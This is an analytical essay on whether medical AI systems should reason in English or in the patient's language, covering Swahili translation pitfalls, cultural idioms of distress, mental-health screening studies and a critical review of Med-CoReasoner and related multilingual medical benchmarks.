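A Swahili reasoning trace is worth having for a nurse who reads only Swahili if it reduces accuracy only slightly, and the reduction has to be measured on the model the clinic will use. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, forcing R1-Llama-70B to reason in Swahili lowered its accuracy by one point. When Qwen3-14B was forced to do so, its traces were readable but its answers were no better than guessing.

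## What is lost when a patient's account is put into English

A developer who wants a model to reason in English for a Swahili speaker can use translation software to put the question into English and the model's answer into Swahili. This workaround is common because it is cheap and needs no new model, but it fails if the English version leaves out something the diagnosis depends on.

### One complaint, translated twice

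Suppose a woman in Zanzibar writes in Swahili that for two months she has had *mawazo mengi*, and that the thoughts *yamenizidi*. She wakes at *saa tisa usiku* and can't get back to sleep. She takes *dawa ya presha*, and she asks what is wrong with her. The case is invented, but the phrases are ordinary Swahili, and each has a tempting wrong translation:

| What could go wrong | Original | Meaning | Poor translation |
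| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symptom | *mawazo mengi* | Weighed down by worry (literally "many thoughts") | "lots of ideas" |
| Severity | *yamenizidi* | They have become too much for me | "they have increased" |
| Time | *saa tisa usiku* | 3 a.m. (literally "hour nine at night") | "nine at night" |
| Drug | *dawa ya presha* | Blood-pressure tablets | "medicine for stress" |
| Instruction in the reply | "Take it at 8 a.m." | *saa mbili asubuhi* (literally "hour two in the morning") | *saa nane*, which is 2 o'clock |

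The times differ because Swahili speakers count the hours from about six in the morning and six in the evening.

If the translation contained the first four mistakes, the model would receive a message from someone who has lots of ideas, wakes at nine in the evening and takes something for stress. A doctor who read the Swahili would suspect depression, since waking in the small hours is a typical sign, and would ask about suicidal thoughts. The English message is grammatical and plausible, so nothing in it would prompt the model to check for mistakes.

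Small risks also add up. If each of the five items had a 98% chance of being translated correctly, independently of the others, all five would be correct only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). A competent translator gets all five right, and the strongest models probably do too, but a small model that knows little Swahili is more likely to make a mistake.

Researchers who adapt health questionnaires find that human translators lose meaning in the same places. *Depression, suicidal ideation, and associated factors* describes a questionnaire for rural Haiti. The literal Haitian Creole for "loss of interest" made people there think of not wanting to help others, and they took "indecisiveness" to mean lacking the power to decide.

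An English translation can lose differences in severity when it uses one word for two distinct terms. People with HIV interviewed in Uganda for *Okweraliikirira and Okwenyamira* generally described the first term (worry or apprehension) as a milder state than the second (being deep in thoughts). An English summary that used "worried" for both would hide a patient's decline from the first state to the second.

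Questions about how often symptoms occur also cause trouble. In *Cognitive interviewing to assess and adapt three measures of mental health symptoms*, some Ugandan participants could hardly distinguish "how much" they were bothered from "how often". In *Detection of depression in low resource settings*, Kohrt, Luitel and colleagues (2016) adapted the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire used worldwide, for rural Nepal. Its answers include "several days" and "more than half the days", and people in the discussion groups tried to recall each day of the past fortnight. The researchers changed the answers to words like "sometimes" and "usually", and added pictures of a water glass filled to different levels.

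Most of these examples concern questions translated out of English. They matter because a chatbot should ask follow-up questions, and a patient who misunderstands one will give a misleading answer even if the software translates her answer perfectly.

### How well models translate prepared leaflets

The most detailed recent test of medical translation, *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026), had encouraging results. It tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 on 22 American patient leaflets, half about vaccines and half about cancer. Each model translated the leaflets into eight languages, which the researchers classed as high-resource (Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese), medium-resource (Korean and Arabic) or low-resource (Tagalog and Haitian Creole). The models completed 702 of the 704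 translations, and a content filter blocked the other two.

Each model then translated its own version back into English without seeing the original. The researchers scored how closely the result matched the meaning of the original leaflet, on a scale from 0 to 1, using LaBSE, a program that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. They also had other models do the back-translation, compared the models' translations with professional ones and with each other, and counted how many medical terms the models had left in English.

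| Measure | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of back-translation to the original | Spanish 0.954, Vietnamese 0.953 | Haitian Creole 0.955, Tagalog 0.950 |
| Closeness to a professional translation (COMET score) | 0.879 | 0.837 |
| Agreement between different models | 0.945 | 0.937 |
| English medical terms left in English | 20.5% | 46.3% |

On the first measure, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Using a different model for the back-translation changed the average by less than 0.001, so the models were not just making sense of their own odd phrasing. But the translations for low-resource languages were significantly further from the professional ones. Anyaegbuna and colleagues suggest that the models may have phrased things differently while keeping the meaning. That is possible, but nobody who spoke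 the languages checked whether the meaning was kept.

Back-translation can't prove that a translation is faithful, because a literal translation can return to the original English and still mislead its readers. The Haitian Creole phrase that people took as "not wanting to help others" would probably have been translated back as "loss of interest" and scored well. The researchers in Haiti found the problem by asking Haitians what the phrase meant to them. Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that scores like these can miss an invented dose, or "take" changed to "do not take". They conclude that their data can't justify dropping human review of critical documents.

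Leaflets are also much easier to translate than a patient's own words, because an editor has already removed the ambiguity, the sentences are complete, and the vocabulary is standard. The study used leaflets that had already been professionally translated into all eight languages, so the models may have been trained on some of them. Even among leaflets, the type of text mattered more than the language. The cancer leaflets averaged 0.984 and the vaccine leaflets 0.919, perhaps because the cancer leaflets use simpler language.

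The woman in Zanzibar writes one unedited message, which may contain spelling mistakes and slang, and no professional version of it exists. A hospital can pay someone to check 22 leaflets once and use them for years, but it can't pay someone to check every incoming message. The study tested translation only out of English, whereas the workaround starts by translating into English.

There is less evidence on that step. *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (2026) says that general models often fail to interpret the idioms, proverbs and metaphors Nigerians use for emotional distress, and gives this as a reason for building a specialized one. The claim is plausible and comes from people who know the language, but it is not a measured error rate.

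### Illness concepts with no single English word

Some complaints are hard to translate because English has no matching concept in everyday use. The Shona word *kufungisisa* means "thinking too much". According to *"Thinking a Lot" Among the Khwe of South Africa*, Zimbabweans use it both for a symptom of emotional illness and for its cause, and over 130 studies worldwide have reported similar expressions. Koreans speak of *hwabyung*, roughly "fire illness", which they attribute to anger a person has had to hold in, often over unfair treatment.

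In the late 1970s, the American psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman gave clinicians a way to think about such terms. He argued that patient and doctor each have an "explanatory model" of the illness, meaning their ideas about what caused it, why it began when it did, how serious it is and what should be done. The two models can clash without either person noticing. Kleinman recommended asking patients what they call the problem and what they fear most about it, among other questions.

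American psychiatry later adopted a version of this. The fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-5, replaced the label "culture-bound syndrome" with three concepts, described in the Foundation for Psychocultural Research's *DSM-5 on Culture*. A cultural syndrome is a set of symptoms that tend to occur together and that local people recognise as a pattern. An idiom of distress is a shared way of talking about suffering, and need not involve particular symptoms. A cultural explanation is a locally recognised cause.

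*Kufungisisa* can express distress and explain its cause at the same time, so a one-word translation is risky. "Anxiety" conveys some of the distress but leaves out the patient's belief that thinking too much is making her ill. A doctor who knows about that belief can ask what she is thinking about and explain a treatment in terms that make sense to her.

Nepali has two terms that a translator could easily merge. Kohrt and colleagues explain that people distinguish "heart-mind" problems, which affect emotions and memories, from "brain-mind" problems, which affect reason and behaviour. Heart-mind problems are common and carry little stigma, while brain-mind problems, such as psychosis, carry a lot. The English phrase "mental health problem" would cover both, so it could offend someone who had admitted only to a heart-mind problem.

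### Whether local concepts improve screening

Kohrt and colleagues measured how much these terms overlap with depression. They asked 125 patients at rural Nepali clinics whether they had heart-mind or brain-mind problems, and trained counsellors then diagnosed depression in a structured interview. Of the 17 patients with depression, 16 reported heart-mind problems, but so did 79 of the 108 patients without it. If software translated "heart-mind problems" as "depression", it would be wrong for 79 of the 95 patients who reported them.

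The term is still useful as an opening question. The researchers worked out a three-step procedure. A health worker first asks about heart-mind problems, then whether these interfere with daily life, and gives the full PHQ-9 only to patients who answer yes to both. Here are the results with and without the two opening questions:

| | PHQ-9 for everyone | Two local questions first |
| --- | --- | --- |
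| Patients who need the full PHQ-9 | 125 | 59 |
| Depressed patients found (of 17) | 16 | 15 |
| Patients wrongly flagged | 22 | 18 |

Using the local concept halved the work, which matters at a clinic where staff must read the questions aloud to patients who can't read, but it did not find more people with depression. There were only 17 cases, so the loss of one patient could easily be due to chance. The researchers also developed and tested the procedure on the same patients.

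*The Shona Symptom Questionnaire* (1997) describes how researchers in Zimbabwe collected local idioms of distress, combined them with items from an international questionnaire, and gave the resulting 56 questions to 302 clinic patients. They kept the 14 questions that best predicted mental disorder. According to *Prevalence and Correlates of Common Mental Disorders among Mothers of Young Children*, seven of these came from the international questionnaire, including sadness and poor sleep, and seven were local, including "thinking too much".

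In *Validation of Shona Symptom Questionnaire (SSQ-14), Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)*, Ceccolini, Dambi and colleagues (2025) compared the Shona questionnaire with two international ones in Zanzibar. They translated all three into Swahili, gave them to 475 people and had a psychiatrist assess each person. Their main measure, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a disorder scores higher than a randomly chosen person without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The area was 0.78 for the Shona questionnaire, 0.69 for the PHQ-9 and 0.70 for the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire.

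The advantage may come from local idioms, but it may also arise because the Shona questionnaire covers both depression and anxiety, while each of the others focuses on one. In Zimbabwe itself there was hardly any difference. *Feasibility and Acceptability of a Task-Shifted Intervention* cites a sensitivity (the share of people with a disorder that a test detects) of 84% for the Shona questionnaire and 85% for a translated PHQ-9. Specificity, the share of people without a disorder that the test correctly clears, was 73% and 69% respectively. A carefully adapted foreign questionnaire can therefore work about as well as a local one, but adapting it takes effort, and a chatbot that translates each message in a second skips that step.

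### The same post judged in English and in Chinese

Even an accurate translation can change a model's judgment. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (Xu and Hu, 2026), cited by Bui and colleagues, found that GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B rated depression as less severe in Chinese than in English. Xu and Hu took English social media posts already labeled by severity (minimal, mild, moderate or severe) and machine-translated them into Chinese. Each model classified every post 30 times in each language, and Xu and Hu used the most frequent answer.

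GPT-4o underestimated the severity of 43 posts in Chinese but not in English, and of 11 in English but not in Chinese. For Qwen3-32B, the counts were 46 and 17. The difference was clearest for moderate and severe posts, where underestimating is most dangerous. GPT-4o also overestimated more posts only in English (38) than only in Chinese (19), so English did not reduce every kind of error. Overall, GPT-4o was right 44.6% of the time in English and 43.3% in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B 44.7% and 41.7%, so neither model should decide who needs urgent help in either language.

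Xu and Hu suggest that the models absorbed different attitudes from English and Chinese text. To support this, they had the models fill in questionnaires about the stigma of mental illness, and the answers were mostly more stigmatising in Chinese. On a five-point scale of how ashamed a person would feel to seek help, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 in Chinese and 2.33 in English. But the questionnaire answers and the shift on the posts may have separate causes. Translation may have made the posts sound milder, although a second translation system gave broadly similar results. The instructions also changed language along with the posts, so either change could have caused the shift.

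The study doesn't test whether it is better to translate a Chinese patient's words into English, because English speakers wrote all the posts. Someone who thinks in Chinese may describe depression differently. Clinical studies have repeatedly found that Chinese patients, on average, report more bodily symptoms such as tiredness and pain, while Western patients emphasise sadness and loss of interest. Even if a translator rendered "I'm tired and my back hurts" perfectly, a model reasoning in English would still need to identify depression as a possibility.

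Sakai, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reproduce this pattern in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*. They told five models to answer as a depressed person from one of six countries and to choose from 14 symptoms. With English prompts, the models chose more bodily symptoms for Asian personas in only three of 30 settings. Prompts in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi brought the choices closer to the clinical pattern in 15 of the 30. The improvement was statistically significant for only one model, and GPT-4o's choices moved further from the pattern.

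Four of the five models were small, and all five are now old. The test also gives higher scores to models that apply a group average, which is a poor way to treat an individual. Many Chinese patients say they are sad, and a good model would respond to what each one wrote.

### Whether a concept needs its own word

Premise 3 holds that faithful medical reasoning must be done in the patient's language. A defender of this premise might argue from these cases that English can't express the Shona concept of *kufungisisa* because it has no word for it, so a model that reasons in English must leave the concept out.

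The second step is wrong because a language without a word for something can borrow one or describe the thing in a phrase. English-speaking doctors took *kwashiorkor*, the name of a severe form of childhood malnutrition, from the Ga language of Ghana in the 1930s, and have reasoned about it in English ever since. ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, has a chapter on traditional medicine that defines diagnoses from China, Japan and Korea in English, such as "liver qi stagnation". Someone can apply those definitions correctly without speaking Chinese or believing that the diagnoses are medically sound. The researchers who explained heart-mind problems also did so in English, in an English-language journal.

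Concepts can also survive translation. Nepali has no word equivalent to "depression", yet *Cross-cultural validation of two scales to assess mental wellbeing* found that the PHQ-9, originally written in English, still captured the concept among Nepali speakers. The Shona questionnaire, including its idioms, worked in Swahili.

An English gloss never captures everything. "Thinking too much" lacks the associations that *kufungisisa* has for someone who grew up with it. But speakers of the same language don't share all their associations either. When Kohrt and colleagues asked Nepali discussion groups about a question on suicide, high-caste men objected that only "mad" people have such thoughts. Women in other groups called suicide a serious problem and linked it to overwork and fights with husbands. A model reasoning in Nepali would still have to determine which view a particular patient held.

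Medical reasoning needs only those associations of a patient's words that would change her care, such as those that show how ill she is, what she thinks caused the illness and which treatments she would accept. A translator can preserve these by keeping the original phrase and adding a note, as in "*mawazo mengi* (literally 'many thoughts'; a common way of saying that worry is weighing on someone; ask about sleep and mood)". The model can then reason in English without losing the concept.

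Someone has to write the note that explains a patient's idiom in English. For a model to do so, it must know the concept and recognise it in ordinary speech, where patients seldom use the textbook term. A Zimbabwean woman might write only that her thoughts won't let her sleep. Bui and colleagues cite research finding that models trained mainly on Western text lacked concepts and terms from traditional Chinese medicine, and such models may well lack Shona idioms too.

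This reply is reasonable, but it replaces a claim about language with one about what a particular model has learned, which researchers can test. It also gives no reason to favour reasoning in Shona, because a model trained on too little Shona to recognise *kufungisisa* in a patient's message will not acquire the concept by writing its reasoning trace in Shona.

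## Comparing medical reasoning in English, in the patient's language and in both

Few studies have directly tested which language of reasoning gives better medical answers. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-3.2 translated health exam questions and told the models to think either in English or in the language of the question. On average, the models scored higher when thinking in English, and the difference was largest in Swahili. This result agrees with most of the evidence from mathematics and science, including *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asia on which English reasoning helped most in low-resource languages.

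Gao and colleagues nevertheless suspect that reasoning only in English loses medical knowledge that local-language text preserves better, so their system, Med-CoReasoner, reasons in both English and the patient's language. They published it in July 2026 in the proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology.

### How Med-CoReasoner combines two traces

One of their examples is an exam question about frostbite. A 45-year-old man entered hospital three weeks ago with frostbite in both feet, and all the toes on his right foot have since turned black. He now has a slight fever and is increasingly confused. Cellulitis, a spreading skin infection, has reached the middle of his foot. The task is to choose the best of ten treatments, including antibiotics, removing dead tissue from the toes, and amputation.

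For an Italian user, the system works like this:

1. It translates the question into English.
2. The model answers each version separately, reasoning in English for one and in Italian for the other. Neither run has access to the other.
3. The model reduces each trace to a short, ordered list of medical concepts. The English list starts with "severe frostbite" and "dry gangrene" (dead, dried-out tissue) and ends with "cellulitis". The Italian list runs from *congelamento grave* (severe frostbite) to *cellulite mesopiede* (cellulitis of the midfoot).
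4. A program merges the lists, with the English one as the backbone.
5. The system searches English and Italian medical documents and keeps the most relevant ones.
6. The model receives the original Italian question, the merged list and the documents, and writes its reasoning and answer in Italian. Its instructions are to treat the list as a draft and correct it against the documents.

The rule for merging the lists is

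merged list = all English concepts + each local concept whose highest similarity to any English concept is above 0.5

A separate program, BGE-M3, scores how similar two phrases are in meaning, even when they are in different languages. A score near 1 means a very close match.

Suppose the Italian phrase *cellulite mesopiede* scores 0.42 against "severe frostbite", 0.48 against "dry gangrene", 0.83 against "cellulitis" and 0.55 against "sepsis". These scores are made up, and "sepsis" has been added to the end of the English list for illustration. The phrase goes next to "cellulitis" in the merged list because that score is the highest. To choose the side, the program compares the average score for the concepts before "cellulitis" (0.45) with the average for those after it (0.55). The second is higher, so the phrase goes between "cellulitis" and "sepsis".

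The Italian phrase adds the location of the infection, which is useful because an infection that has spread beyond the dead toes is more dangerous. But the location was already in the question, so it isn't information that appeared only in Italian.

Gao and colleagues also show answers to this question in Korean. GPT-5.1 on its own recommended antibiotics first. Med-CoReasoner's answer was that surgeons must remove the dead tissue, because antibiotics alone can't clear an infection that the tissue keeps feeding. The expert review favoured the second answer. Its reasoning is better, but it would apply equally in the United States and Korea.

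### How much the combination improves accuracy

The main test, MMLU-ProX-Health, has 687 multiple-choice questions in each of eight languages other than English. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model and method | Average of eight languages | Swahili |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 67.94 | 61.86 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 67.12 | 60.99 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning with retrieval | 69.86 | 65.60 |
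| GPT-4o in Med-CoReasoner | 71.91 | 69.14 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.39 | 67.89 |
| GPT-5.1 in Med-CoReasoner | 77.42 | 75.98 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 65.15 | 51.67 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 in Med-CoReasoner | 72.50 | 68.85 |
| Qwen3-30B | 56.42 | 27.22 |
| Qwen3-30B in Med-CoReasoner | 61.72 | 39.01 |

Every model improved with Med-CoReasoner, and the gains were largest in Swahili. GPT-5.1 on its own scored 4.0 points lower in Swahili than it averaged in the other seven languages. With Med-CoReasoner, the difference was 1.6 points.

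The GPT-4o rows allow the fairest comparison, because they include a version with retrieval but without the second language. Med-CoReasoner scored 4 points higher than GPT-4o alone, but only 2 points higher than ordinary step-by-step reasoning with retrieval, so about half of the gain didn't require reasoning in two languages. Med-CoReasoner scored higher than the retrieval version in all eight languages, by 0.4 points in Italian to 3.8 in Korean. The GPT-5.1 rows don't include a retrieval version, so retrieval may account for much of that model's six-point gain.

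Qwen3-30B, the smallest of the four models and the closest to what a clinic might run itself, had mixed results in Swahili. It gained almost 12 points on this test, but on the medical part of Global-MMLU, another translated exam, it scored 51.0% alone and 50.8% with Med-CoReasoner. DeepSeek-3.2 gained 14 points in Swahili on the same exam.

The extra accuracy also takes more time and money, because the steps above need about six model calls per question, compared with one for a direct answer. Gao and colleagues recommend the system for non-urgent cases, which would exclude a child who has just had a convulsion.

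### Long answers

Because exam questions come with answer options, Gao and colleagues built a second benchmark, MultiMed-X, which includes questions that need a written answer. It covers Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. Each language has 200 consumer health questions and 150 items in which the model judges whether one medical statement follows from another. The team machine-translated all the items from English, and two bilingual experts corrected the translations in each language, except Yoruba, which had one expert.

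GPT-4o rated the long answers from 1 to 5. These are the overall ratings for GPT-5.1, including the original English questions:

| Language | GPT-5.1 alone | With Med-CoReasoner | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 4.43 | 4.60 | 0.18 |
| Chinese | 4.44 | 4.53 | 0.10 |
| Japanese | 4.33 | 4.43 | 0.10 |
| Korean | 4.39 | 4.54 | 0.15 |
| Thai | 4.49 | 4.66 | 0.17 |
| Swahili | 4.33 | 4.55 | 0.22 |
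| Zulu | 4.16 | 4.42 | 0.26 |
| Yoruba | 4.09 | 4.45 | 0.36 |

Questions asked in English can't benefit from a second language, yet the rating rose more for them than for questions in any of the four Asian languages. Retrieval and the extra steps must therefore produce a substantial gain by themselves, although Gao and colleagues don't discuss the English result in this way. Only the three African languages had a clearly larger gain than English.

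The automated judge may also have rewarded longer answers. Ratings for completeness rose in every language, while ratings for safety fell by at most 0.07 points in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Drops this small are weak evidence of harm, but the advantage of Med-CoReasoner's long answers is mainly that they cover more.

### What happened when parts were removed

In an ablation study, Gao and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. On MMLU-ProX, removing English lowered performance the most, especially in lower-resource languages. On the long questions, which they tested in the three African languages, removing the local language lowered performance the most, notably in Swahili and Yoruba. They conclude that English provides a strong framework for reasoning while the local language preserves culturally specific details.

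The first half of this conclusion fits the other evidence. The second half is less certain because "removing the local language" removed both the reasoning and the documents in that language. A Swahili answer could have become worse because the model no longer reasoned in Swahili, or because it no longer had a Swahili text to take the right medical terms from. The second explanation is plausible for long answers, since unsuitable medical terms were common in *HealMed*'s Swahili answers.

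When Gao and colleagues removed retrieval altogether, scores in Italian and Swahili rose slightly. This is some evidence against the second explanation, because it suggests that the Swahili documents may not have helped much. But Italian was included only in the exam tests, so the finding may not apply to long answers, where a model has to write the text itself. An ablation that removed Swahili reasoning but kept the Swahili documents would settle the question.

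### Whether local reasoning carries local knowledge

The system is also a poor test of the claim that a local language holds knowledge missing from English, because its merging rule keeps a local concept only if it resembles one in the English trace. Suppose a Shona trace contains *kufungisisa*, and the English trace contains only "poor sleep" and "headache". If the Shona word's similarity score with each is below 0.5, the program discards it. The rule is therefore most likely to discard concepts with no English counterpart, which are the ones the local trace is supposed to contribute.

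This is an inference from the published rule, and Gao and colleagues don't report how many local concepts the program discarded. The loss may be smaller in practice. Their more detailed version of the procedure compares each local concept with the growing merged list, so a concept can also enter by resembling a local concept already accepted. The model also receives the original question again in the last step, so it could still use the patient's own word from there, though the local reasoning would then have added nothing.

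The documents are not very local either, since most come from the MSD Manuals, a reference work from the American drug company Merck. Searching its Swahili edition can supply correct Swahili terms, but it won't show which malaria drug Tanzania recommends this year. The benchmarks are also not very local because their questions were first written in English. A translated question rarely depends on a concept that only Swahili speakers use, so a model could lose every such concept and still score well.

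Gao and colleagues also asked four physicians to compare Med-CoReasoner's explanations with those of GPT-5.1 without knowing which was which. The physicians were native speakers of Spanish, Chinese, Korean and Japanese, and each compared ten pairs of explanations. On "localization", they preferred Med-CoReasoner in 21 of the 40 pairs and GPT-5.1 in six, with 13 ties. On medical soundness, they preferred Med-CoReasoner in 18 pairs and GPT-5.1 in 11, with 11 ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

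The localization result is encouraging, but it measures how natural the explanations sounded to physicians in the local clinical context. This is narrower than local knowledge, because a physician could reasonably prefer better Spanish medical phrasing even if the medical content was identical. Two of the Spanish questions, on which nerve to numb for a biopsy inside the lower lip and how fatty acids travel in the blood, have answers that don't depend on the country.

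The researchers also included only questions that both systems had answered correctly. This made sense for comparing explanations, but it excluded any case in which local reasoning corrected a wrong answer. None of the physicians reviewed an African language, where the measured gains were largest. The blinding may also have been imperfect. In the nerve example, Med-CoReasoner's explanation refers to "the context provided", which would reveal that the system had been given documents.

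In another experiment, Gao and colleagues deliberately misplaced some French concepts in the merged list, attaching each one to the fifth most similar English concept. Accuracy was 77.4% with no misplaced concepts, 76.4% with one, 76.7% with three, 76.6% with five and 75.5% with ten. These results are equally good evidence that the system tolerates mistakes, as they conclude, and that the position of the local concepts hardly matters. Both may be true, because the model can recover the correct order from the question and the documents. French is a high-resource language, so the experiment is weak evidence about Swahili.

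In a final check, smaller models were trained on Med-CoReasoner's explanations. Their average accuracy over six languages was 1.9 to 2.9 points higher than when they were trained on the explanations in an existing dataset. The new explanations are therefore probably better for training, but the comparison didn't include explanations that the same model produced by reasoning only in English.

Med-CoReasoner therefore probably improves answers in low-resource languages, but it is much less certain that it does so because the local-language reasoning trace contributes medical knowledge that English lacks.

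### Training on traces in three languages

A developer can also train a model to reason in the user's language. For *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025) produced more than 500,000 medical reasoning traces in English, Italian and Spanish. They collected Wikipedia's medical pages and kept only topics covered in all three languages, about 8,500 pages in each. For each exam question, a program retrieved relevant passages in the same language. A model then received the passages, the question and the correct answer, and wrote a trace leading to that answer.

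Ten open models improved by an average of 5.8 points when they saw two questions solved this way before each new question, compared with seeing only the questions and answers. The training experiments separate the ingredients better. These are average scores for Llama 3.1 8B over three exams and three languages:

| Training material | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Questions and answers | 51.6% |
| The same, plus reasoning traces | 54.3% |
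| The same, with traces based on Wikipedia | 56.7% |
| The same, trained on all three languages together | 57.6% |

Adding medical content from Wikipedia helped about as much as adding reasoning. Combining the three languages helped less and did not help in every case. On MedExpQA, the only exam with manually checked translations, combining them raised the Spanish score from 46.2% to 54.3% but lowered the Italian score from 61.7% to 58.0%.

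No version of this experiment changed only the language of reasoning. Ferrazzi and colleagues compared their traces with English-only ones from other teams, and theirs usually gave better results. Their best model beat the strongest earlier one by 7 points on average but by only 1.7 in English. This suggests that training in the user's language is worthwhile, but the other teams' traces also differed in length and medical content, and most came from different models. The researchers also told the models trained on English-only traces to respond in the language of the question, so those models had to reason in a way their training hadn't covered.

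Eleven doctors reviewed 75 of the trained model's explanations in their own languages, with one doctor per explanation. Ferrazzi and colleagues conclude that the main weakness was limited medical knowledge and that faulty logic was a smaller problem. If so, changing the language of the trace would help only when the model can draw on more medical knowledge in the new language. But the distinction is hard to draw, because their examples of missing knowledge include overlooking part of a patient's history and misapplying a standard diagnostic procedure, which many doctors would call poor reasoning.

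They also warn against treating the traces as faithful explanations of how a model reached its answer. This warning is especially relevant here because the model that wrote the training traces already had the answers.

### Studies that change the language of the case

Other medical studies compare results on whole cases in two languages. These studies are easier to run, but a difference may come from how the model reads the case, how it reasons or how well it writes the answer. Bazoge and colleagues, for example, changed the language of the case and of the required response together, so the advantage they found for English could have arisen at any of these stages.

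*Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* comes closer to separating them. It tested GPT-4 and Mixtral on descriptions of epilepsy symptoms in French, Spanish and Chinese, with instructions either in English or in the language of the symptoms. Compared with using English throughout, GPT-4's performance fell by 1.9% with English instructions and 1.4% with instructions in the language of the symptoms. Mixtral's fell by 2.4% and 8%, so English instructions prevented most of the loss for the weaker model. However, the study changed the language of the instructions, and a model doesn't always reason in that language.

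Brazilian case reports test local knowledge better than translated American exams do. *Beyond English benchmarks* (Souza, Melo and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on matched Portuguese and English versions of 2,892 case reports from Brazilian medical journals. When the models had to name the diagnosis, they were 7.5 to 12.1 points more accurate in English. Even Sabiá-4, which a Brazilian company trained further on Portuguese text, was 10.7 points more accurate in English.

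The English advantage mostly disappeared when the models listed possible diagnoses or proposed treatment. Souza and colleagues conclude that language affects knowledge retrieval more than reasoning. That is a possible explanation, but they also scored the tasks differently. They compared each list of possible diagnoses with a list written by another model, a less exact standard than the diagnosis in the published report.

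If Portuguese held knowledge that English lacked, it should help most with diseases common in Brazil. One case fits this idea. It describes patients with inflammation of the brain and spinal cord during an outbreak, and the correct diagnosis was chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. DeepSeek-R1 got it right in Portuguese but blamed a different virus in English. Over all 219 cases of tropical disease, though, every model still scored higher in English:

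| Model | English advantage, all cases | English advantage, tropical diseases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.5 points | 4.1 points |
| o3-mini | 8.1 points | 4.2 points |
| Sabiá-4 | 10.7 points | 6.7 points |
| MedGemma-27B | 12.1 points | 15.5 points |

The smaller advantage in the first three models is consistent with Portuguese carrying some local knowledge, but with 219 cases the change could be chance. Most of these diseases are also well covered in English-language research, so they are a weak test of this. The translation may also have favoured English, because the translating model worked from the full report, including the diagnosis, and could have chosen words that pointed towards it.

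An exam written in Chinese gave the opposite result. *Knowledge localization is associated with higher performance of domestic large language models* tested models on 562 questions for Chinese radiation oncologists, both in Chinese and in a professional English translation. DeepSeek scored 85.2% in Chinese and 80.8% in English. Qwen's drop, from 86.3% to 83.3%, was not statistically significant, and Gemini and GPT scored about the same in both languages. If the translation had seriously damaged the questions, Gemini and GPT should have lost accuracy too. It is more likely that DeepSeek learned some of this medicine mainly from Chinese text and retrieves it better in Chinese. This is some of the best evidence that models contain medical knowledge learned from local-language text, but Chinese has an enormous medical literature, so the finding may not extend to languages with a smaller one.

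The language can also change a model's questions. *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (2026) used Qwen 2.5 models to interview patients before a consultation. In Korean, the models' questions covered a wider range of symptoms and produced a fuller history. The English questions repeatedly returned to one symptom, but the models reached the correct diagnosis more often in English. A doctor who wants a complete history might prefer the Korean interview despite its lower diagnostic accuracy.

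### The experiment that would decide the matter

A direct test of premise 3 would change only the language of the reasoning trace. A study outside medicine, *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026), did much of this. It trained pairs of models on the same questions and answers in French, German, Spanish, Chinese or Swahili. One model in each pair learned to reason in that language and the other in English. The gap between them was only 1.9% to 3.1% in the four high-resource languages and 3.5% in Swahili.

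Training in Swahili raised scores far more than changing the language the model reasoned in. A model trained only in English averaged 38% on the Swahili tests, and the model trained to reason in Swahili averaged 67%. Comparing only those two models would overstate the benefit of reasoning in Swahili, because most of the gain came from learning the language.

A medical version should begin with cases that clinicians write in Swahili, based on how patients describe their problems. As partial precedents, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* used cases designed in Kenya around the work of front-line nurses, and *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026) used 30 cases of real patients in Polish and English. Half of the new cases should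 depend on a local expression such as *degedege* or *mawazo mengi*, and half should be medically similar but use plain words. If reasoning in Swahili preserves local meaning, it should help mainly with the cases that depend on local expressions.

Every version of the model would read the same Swahili message and the same passages from the national guidelines, and would answer in Swahili. Only the reasoning would differ:

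| Reasoning | Why include it |
| --- | --- |
| One trace in English | The usual practice |
| One trace in Swahili | What premise 3 requires |
| One trace in each language, combined | The approach of Med-CoReasoner |
| Two traces in English, combined | Shows whether a second language helps more than a second attempt |

The last row is the most important control for the Med-CoReasoner experiments, because two attempts at a problem often produce a better answer than one, whatever language they are in. The researchers should also check that each trace is in the intended language and repeat the test without the guidelines, because an English guideline might make English reasoning easier.

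Tanzanian clinicians would then judge the Swahili answers without seeing the traces or knowing which version produced each answer. They should mark separately whether each answer preserved the patient's meaning, was medically correct and suited the local health system, because a single mark would again combine problems that need different fixes.

The number of cases needed depends on how often two versions disagree. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual level of statistical significance, it is roughly

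cases needed = 7.85 × *d* ÷ *g*²

Here *d* is the share of cases that only one version gets right, and *g* is the difference in accuracy worth detecting. If *d* is 15%, detecting a five-point difference takes about 470 cases. Detecting a two-point difference, like Med-CoReasoner's advantage over retrieval with GPT-4o, takes about 2,900.

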